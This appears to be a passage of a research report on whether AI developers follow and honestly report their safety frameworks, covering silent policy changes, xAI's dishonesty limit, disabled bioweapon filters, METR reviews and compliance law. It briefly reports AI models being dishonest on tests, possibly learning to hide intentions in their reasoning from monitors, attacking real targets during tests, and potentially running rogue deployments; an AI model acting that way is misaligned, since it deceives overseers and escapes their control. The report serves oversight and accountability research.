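| Only the commitment or the general subject | Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds | 134 (34%) |
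| Nothing specific | OpenAI weakened a promise to keep enabling research and testing by outsiders and governments, which none of its 12 changelog items mentioned | 118 (30%) |

Of the 392 changes, 252 (64%) were silent under a strict standard, which counts a change as silent unless the account identifies both the change and its direction. The share falls to 30% under a lenient standard, which counts only the changes in the last row.

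Neither figure includes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure does not show that the frameworks shrank, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those are included, the share falls to 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

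Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned the subject about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker. Zhu considers this consistent with Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

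### How far to trust the count

Language models did much of this coding. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest, had the model repeat the work three times, and re-examined the 249 commitments where any run differed from the existing codes. No one else coded the commitments independently.

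The lenient rate is the least secure of the main results. The re-examination lowered it from 53% to 30%, because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on how fully the developer had announced each change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%.

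The results give little sign that Anthropic's model was lenient toward Anthropic, which was also one of the developers under study. In the company's two traced revisions, 88% of the changes to existing commitments (103 of 117) were weakenings, removals or relocations. A larger problem is that the models all followed Zhu's rules, so their agreement cannot show that the rules were sound. The strict rate also depends on the size of the units, and it fell to 49% when Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document.

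### How a better answer can refer to a weaker promise

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show why survey answers from different years can be hard to compare. The company described *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

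Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, the delay would last until it can make a strong safety case or loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, the delay would last until it can match them.

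In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the two versions of the policy and find that Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into its recommendations for the industry. It also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

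Suppose Anthropic trains a model powerful enough to require that security standard but cannot meet it. Under version 2.2, it would have had to stop unless it used an escape clause that allowed weaker protections if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, if neither of the two situations applied, it could continue, publish its risk assessment, and truthfully report that it had fully implemented its policy. The gap between policy and practice would have closed because Anthropic had promised less, without any improvement in security.

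Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments, but the explanation did not list every change. Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision, of which 58 were silent under the strict standard and 27 under the lenient one. Those 27 include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 came through without a material change. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

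Anthropic gave the same answer, "substantially implemented", in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The first answer must have concerned version 2.2 and the second a version of the rewritten policy, so the matching answers are not evidence of steady performance. It is unclear which version the second answer concerned, because the institute sent out its questions in April 2026 and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists new versions on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July.

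Even a version number may not identify the exact text of a framework. Zhu found that by late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework with an altered text still labelled version 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing models, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and defends the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones, although people could easily have thought the policy was binding. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky also said that the old policy had created strong pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not believe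 that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements. But if the pressure was real, loosening the policy may make Anthropic's later reports about its models more candid, because less depends on their conclusions.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In three cases, critics have accused a developer of releasing a model in breach of its current framework. The clearest case concerns xAI, which published its first full framework on 20 August (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, quotes the framework's condition for deploying a system: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of test questions, and the dishonesty rate is the share on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

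Six days later, the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for xAI's new programming model. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than the rate for its earlier model, Grok 4, but did not mention the limit. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was for programming and it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low, partly because the model was less capable than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks.

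The defence is weak. The sentence that set the limit made no exception for programming models, and xAI noted in the same model card that people could use this model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of an AI system is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as programming models often do. xAI has a better argument in its framework's opening pages, which describe the thresholds as ones it "may utilize". On that reading, no release could have breached the limit because it was never binding. But a reader would hardly expect a condition for deployment to be optional.

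AI Lab Watch noted soon afterwards that xAI had not replied to its criticism. The Information later reported the violation, also using company documents.

xAI's survey answers look different beside these events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes xAI's answer that implementation is "in progress" |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI sets a limit of less than 50% dishonesty for deployment |
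| 26 August 2025 | xAI reports 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 |
| December 2025 | The institute publishes xAI's answer that its framework is "substantially implemented" |
| June 2026 | xAI replaces the numerical limit with a general test of whether risks are acceptable |
| July 2026 | The institute publishes a new index, to which xAI sent no survey reply |

The December answer could have been true, since xAI could have ignored one limit while applying most of its framework, or could have started applying the limit by then. But xAI named no missing elements, so someone who read only the survey would not have learned that the company had released a model well over its own limit a few months earlier.

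Later models scored closer to the limit. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, and Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, gives 47%. That second model scored 63% with reasoning switched off, so whether it met the limit depends on which mode counts. Two results just below the limit are too few to show a pattern like the one in Gujarat, where false pollution readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, and a company inventing its figures would hardly have published 71.9%.

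The June 2026 revision removed the number outsiders could use for such comparisons. Zhu found no published account of the change. If xAI released a model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate today, critics could call it unsafe, but they could no longer point to a numerical limit it had broken.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's case depends on how its Preparedness Framework is interpreted. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, then accused OpenAI of failing to follow the framework.

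According to Gallagher, the Midas Project argues that the "high" rating obliged OpenAI to apply safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims. OpenAI stated in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. It added that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

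No further test of the model would settle this, because the two sides disagree about what OpenAI had promised. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards are due only when a model has an ability that the company cannot reliably measure, so the company cannot reliably tell when they are due. New York employers have similar freedom to decide whether the city's hiring law covers their tools. OpenAI and the Midas Project could sincerely give opposite answers if asked whether the company had followed its framework for this release.

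The obvious remedy is to correct the wording before the next release, which would make the rule clearer. But if OpenAI wrote in its own interpretation, critics would probably see the correction as weakening the rule.

### Google's Deep Think update

Outsiders do not know exactly what Google released. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems in its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

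The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the company said it had also run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this newer model, and that for seven days the public had used a model whose evaluations Google had not published.

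The timing supports that inference but does not prove it. The test score comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep Think is designed to do better than the standard model on hard problems. Comparing the new Deep Think with the previous version would show more clearly how much the update added.

Google's first reply was incomplete, even if true. The quoted rule covers a material increase in performance from any model, so naming the underlying model does not settle whether new evaluations were due. The second reply is a better defence because the quoted words call for evaluations but do not mention publishing them. If Google did evaluate the update before launch, it may have done everything those words required. However, outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that the evaluations took place, which is the kind of evidence this method was supposed to avoid.

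### What outsiders cannot see

All three disputes began with something the company had made public: a test result, a risk rating and an updated product. If xAI had left the MASK result out of its model card, critics would have had nothing to compare with the limit. For many other promises, there is no public evidence of whether the developer kept them. Examples include promises to guard model weights, restrict what staff can do with unreleased models, or have managers consider test results before a launch. If a framework contained 40 promises and outsiders could check only ten, a developer that kept those ten and broke the other 30 would have a clean public record.

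Publicly reported cases cannot show how often developers break their promises, because watchdogs choose which releases to investigate. Suppose they examine the ten most suspicious of 100 releases and correctly find three breaches. The rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 3%, if every unexamined release complied, to 93%, if none did. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch press companies for stronger safety practices, and they have little reason to publicise a release that followed the rules.

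As with the institute's survey, precise and open companies are the easiest to criticise. A developer with a vague framework can nearly always claim to have followed it.

Researchers could get a fairer estimate of how often developers keep their promises by listing every major release in a year, drawing a random sample, and checking each one against all the verifiable promises in force when it came out. They would need an archive of old frameworks like Zhu's, because a company's website may show only the current text, and they would have to report the releases that complied as well as those that didn't. The estimate would still cover only promises that outsiders can check.

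## Evidence from inside AI developers and what the law now requires

Some promises, such as those to guard model weights, can't be checked from public evidence. Outsiders can learn whether a company has kept them when it admits a lapse or opens its records to a reviewer, or when an employee speaks up. Lawmakers have begun to penalise developers that break their published frameworks or make false statements about them.

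### Lapses that Anthropic has admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on a web page that tracks changes to the policy.

| What Anthropic had done | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
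| Replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without revising the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Clarified the passage |
| Left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as step-by-step reasoning, out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps |
| Ran tests in one domain that it had not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins confidently |

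Outsiders can generally believe an admission like this, because a company that met its deadline has no reason to say it didn't. They learn much less from a claim of compliance, which a company might make whether or not it was true.

It is harder to know how serious the lapses were, because Anthropic judged that itself. It concluded that all four posed minimal risk. But the missing techniques could have mattered more than the late tests, because if tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the company may never learn that its framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

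The list also covers only breaches of rules that Anthropic still recognised. It does not mention a 2023 promise to define "warning sign evaluations" before training models at the company's third safety level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the revised policy lacked these evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for changing the policy, which includes board approval. Once a company drops a promise, even if it follows such a process, later failures to do what it promised no longer count as breaches.

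Small admissions also do a company little harm, and they may make the rest of its account more believable. The American companies that reported their own environmental violations tended to admit paperwork failures rather than serious pollution. Anthropic's 2024 list looks similar, but its August 2026 disclosures do not.

### Eleven months without filters

In a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the recording of suspicious exchanges,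 so finding them later required going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then used one of its own models to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse, but this review could not catch misuse that the model had failed to flag.

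The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about. It also raised its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the earlier assessment had not covered these platforms.

The disclosure changes how to read an earlier survey answer. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic described its safety framework as "substantially implemented" and named no missing elements. By then the filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about seven months. Anthropic had apparently not noticed, so even a candid respondent could not have listed the gap unless someone had first checked the platforms.

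Anthropic has also been wrong more than once about the same problem in its training. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it may reveal bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to hide those intentions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it had exposed the reasoning to scoring in 5.1% of the training episodes it examined for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic added that it had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more, so its earlier assurances were mistaken even if they were sincere.

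Companies often find lapses because something prompts them to look. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview. In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure in its safety tests, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own and found incidents in which Claude models had attacked real targets during tests. The earliest of these had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced AI agents.

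The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but rivals may simply have searched less thoroughly.

Anthropic also had one of its own models review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review called the draft candid and largely faithful, but it described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident in full. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The review was hardly independent and took only 24 minutes, but without it readers would not have known that the redacted incident was important.

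### What a compliance review would examine

In a compliance review, an outsider examines whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to keep the risks acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a compliance review could work. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning one by then.

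Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to install filters if the model crosses a threshold. The reviewer would first have to break the promise into points that someone can check, such as which models count as new, who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and where the filters must run. The reviewer could then draw on four kinds of information.

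| Information | Typical sources | What it could show about this promise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts | Who is supposed to run the test and make the decision |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether a test report exists and predates the release |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Whether staff ran the test as described and managers discussed the result |
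| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the filters are running, and on which traffic |

Anthropic's lapse shows why the last row matters. A reviewer who read the company's documents would have learned that it had filters, but would have had to examine the contractors' traffic or the code that handled it to discover that the filters were off for 50,000 people.

Homewood and colleagues describe weaker and stronger packages for outside compliance reviews. In the "minimalist" package, a large accounting firm looks only at structural information, the company publicly acknowledges that the review took place, and no finding delays anything. In the "comprehensive" package, accountants and subject experts review the company every 12 months using all four kinds of information. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. With either package, the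 company could truthfully announce that an outsider had reviewed its compliance.

No single type of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The large accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about the most advanced AI, while groups that evaluate AI models know the technology but have little compliance experience. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two. They also warn that reviewers who want to keep a client may be too favourable, as auditors in Gujarat were when the polluting plants chose and paid them. Concern for their reputation gives reviewers a reason to be stricter.

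Vague promises are also a problem. Anthropic's policy at the time said that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before making final decisions about a model. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with ones that state when the company must consult experts.

Employees may also hold back in interviews. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or doubt that speaking up would change anything. Those with a financial stake in a launch have a reason not to delay it. The company has legal worries too, because a review showing that managers knew about a danger and did nothing could help establish negligence in court. Private interviews and anonymous reporting can reduce some of the employees' fears, but they do little to reduce the company's liability.

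The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, has proposed labelling audits by how much confidence they justify, so that readers can tell a minimal review from a comprehensive one. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit with restricted access to continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception.

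### What METR was allowed to see

METR, the group that compared developers' safety policies, has had some of the closest access to AI companies of any outside group. Its recent reviews assess the risks from AI models and the companies' arguments about those risks. The reviews show what access developers will grant and on what terms, though they are not compliance reviews.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) had judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, which readers of the public version could not have assessed.

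METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with AI models automating research. Anthropic provided more unpublished material, but it could veto publication of the review. To its credit, Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, although the review was critical. Still, if companies can veto reviews, readers can't know how many critical ones went unpublished. METR says it wants to limit such rights in future to removing sensitive information.

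For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

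The four companies could not block the public report, though they had other forms of control:

- Until it approved the use of its unpublished information, a company could leave the exercise without METR disclosing that it had taken part.
- Companies could redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
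- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Because of the first condition, the list names only the four companies that stayed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This admission goes against METR's own interest, so it deserves the same credit as Anthropic's.

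Money is a smaller problem here than it was in Gujarat because donations fund METR, although AI companies also give it access to their models and free use of them. A reviewer funded by donations still needs a company's permission to do its work, so it may be under some of the same pressure as an auditor who wants to be hired again.

### A survey of 16 employees

Some of the evidence that METR examined came from a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because its models had become so good at most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

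METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic told staff at the start of the questionnaire that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

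At first, five of the 16 gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Following up on only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in one direction. Suppose two of the five had misread the question, and so had two of the 11 who answered "unlikely". Anthropic would have corrected the first two and missed the other two. The share of staff reporting a higher risk would then fall, even if the errors had originally cancelled out.

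One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one, as METR (2026) explains in a summary of its original review. After the follow-up, 15 employees had actually put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Readers of the published sentence could not have found the mistake, because it came to light only in METR's correspondence with the company.

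METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field, and would not have been persuaded by the survey alone.

Better surveys would help, and METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities. But developers may depend more on staff opinion as tests stop detecting improvements in their models. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of a newer internal model because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

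### Employees who speak up

Employees can report a breach without waiting for a survey or a reviewer. Anthropic describes three channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 the company published its rules on reporting such violations. AIWI (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, pointed out that these rules were not a complete whistleblowing policy because they did not cover misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy. An update published in March 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

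These documents show that the channels formally exist. To learn whether they work, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff had made, what the company did about them, and what happened to the people who made them. Even then, a year without reports could mean either that staff saw no violations or that they were afraid to report them.

WDBO (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation in September 2026 over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that he was sincere, but his general concern does not identify a promise that Anthropic broke.

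### What the laws require

Most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. Gallagher explains that these rules give the frameworks legal weight but largely leave companies to write and check them.

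California's law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. A separate clause covers statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that falsely told the Future of Life Institute that its framework was "fully implemented" might therefore be breaking the law.

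The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million.

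A fine deters a breach only if the company expects someone to prove it. Let c be the cost of keeping a promise, F the fine for breaking it, and q the chance that a regulator proves the breach. Leaving reputation aside, the fine makes the promise worth keeping only if:

c < q × F

If the fine F is $1 million and the chance q of being fined for breaking the promise is 10%, the fine alone would justify spending at most $100,000 to keep the promise. Many safeguards presumably cost far more. Outside reviews would raise q, and vague wording lowers it.

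Because the law exempts statements made in good faith, it is better at discouraging lies than at making companies look for their own failures. Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk in February 2026 would probably qualify for the exemption, since nothing the company has published suggests that anyone knew about the missing filters. Without the exemption, companies might be afraid to publish any estimate of risk. But a developer that never checks its filters can sincerely believe they work for longer than one that does.

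These duties may not last, because in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws in this way. According to Mowshowitz, the company counts its support for SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the benefits of its work.

### Two frameworks at one company

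A company that faces a penalty for breaking a promise can respond by keeping it or by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with defined tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stronger rules, and other readers might judge the compliance framework less harshly.

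Legal duties can thus make a company's statements both truer and vaguer. Lawyers have good reason to check a statement that could lead to a penalty, which makes it more trustworthy, but also to remove details that would make it easy to disprove. "We will stop training if the model passes this test" may become "we will take appropriate measures", which makes it much easier for the company to report truthfully that it complied.

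A statement that Anthropic follows its framework can now refer to either of two documents. Anthropic is legally required to follow its compliance framework, but on Gallagher's account, knowing that it does so reveals little about specific safeguards. Knowing that it follows its scaling policy would reveal more, but Anthropic has no legal duty to follow that policy. Anthropic lists the two documents together on its page of voluntary commitments, so the difference is easy to miss.

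SB 53 may still give the voluntary policy some indirect force. Its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk appears broad enough to cover what a company says about any of its policies. If that reading is right, Anthropic could legally depart from its scaling policy but could not legally issue a false denial that it had done so. The law would then do more to keep reports honest than to strengthen safeguards.

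### Should companies write their own rules?

The policy analyst Dean Ball says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 partly support him. The company says its teams used the three extra days to get more out of the models, which made the tests better. If a regulator had strictly enforced the deadline, the results would have been weaker.

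Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first scaling policies, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, and he thought a policy could do this without being unbreakable, because falling short of it would be embarrassing. If the penalty for failure is embarrassment, a company might set itself a demanding target that it would never accept as a legal duty. But failure is embarrassing only if outsiders learn of it, either on their own or from the company.

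The case against flexibility is that a company can move a limit just as its models approach it. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons once covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. A revision in May 2026 changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, the company acknowledged that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but said that they did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer using the old wording might well have decided that the models had crossed the threshold.

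Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about, which may be correct. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule, especially in response to a pending event, and thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case should not count.

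Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but wants someone other than the companies to do it. In American financial reporting, the specialist nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and companies cannot rewrite them to improve their own results. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. A developer could then no longer close a gap by changing its own rule. Reviewers would still need enough access to check whether the filters were running.

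## Calculating how much a reported "yes" is worth

Few outsiders can check whether a developer's filters are running, but they can still estimate how much the company's "yes" is worth if they have some idea how often respondents answer wrongly. The usual method comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) develops versions of this correction for antibody surveys and notes that they suit any yes-or-no variable for which validation data exist. Answers about AI rules are yes-or-no variables, but most lack validation data.

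### From the reported rate to the true rate

In a hypothetical survey of 100 school districts, 95% of officials whose district has AI guidelines say so (a sensitivity of 0.95). Of those whose district has none, 40% say so (a specificity of 0.40) and 60% wrongly claim to have some. Sixty officials would report guidelines if no district had them, and 95 would if every district did, so the reported rate must lie between 60% and 95%. The true rate is the number of percentage points by which the reported rate exceeds 60%, divided by the 35 points in that range.

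In the survey of American technology leaders, 79% of districts reported AI guidelines. That is 19 points above the bottom of a 35-point range (60% to 95%), so the true rate would be 19/35, or about 54%.

The same reasoning works for any error rates. The reported rate consists of true "yes" answers plus false ones:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

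true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the reported 79%, with a sensitivity of 0.95 throughout. The error rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Assumed specificity | Reported rate if no district had guidelines | Reported rate if every district had them | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 95% | 0.49 / 0.65 | 75% |
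| 0.40 | 60% | 95% | 0.19 / 0.35 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 95% | 0.09 / 0.25 | 36% |

Specificities this low do occur. In the canteen study by Nathan and colleagues, specificity was about 0.28 for confectionery and 0.65 for sweetened drinks other than soft drinks. District officials may answer more accurately, because a document is easier to check than a canteen.

The assumed sensitivity matters too. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the 54% in the middle row would become 76%.

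Some combinations of error rates are impossible. With a specificity below 0.21, more than 79% of officials would report guidelines even if no district had any, and the formula would give a negative true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers without validation data try a range of plausible error rates and leave out the impossible ones.

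The correction can also raise the reported rate. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, cites a survey of dogs in Egypt in which 3.8% tested positive for a bacterial infection. Because the tests caught only 28.1% of infected dogs, the corrected rate was 13.2%. A survey of institutions could need a similar upward correction if fear of liability kept many institutions from reporting a practice they had.

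Corrected figures are much less precise than they look. Edwards and colleagues corrected the HIV rate in a survey of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive on a rapid test. The corrected rate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

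Suppose researchers measured the error rates of survey answers about AI guidelines in 20 districts that had guidelines and 20 that did not, and found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40. Even if the 607 districts in the technology leaders' survey were a random sample, the estimate of 54% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 87%.

### When everyone gives the same answer

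The correction fails completely for the Australian principals, who all denied selling deep-fried food although trainees reported it in 13 of the 42 schools. If following the rule means selling no fried food, then sensitivity was 1, specificity was 0 and the reported rate was 100%:

true rate = (1 + 0 − 1) / (1 + 0 − 1) = 0 / 0

If all principals report compliance regardless of what their canteens sell, the survey will show 100% compliance whether 13 of the 42 canteens sell fried food or all of them do. Their answers carry no information about the true rate, so the calculation gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and interviewing more principals would not help.

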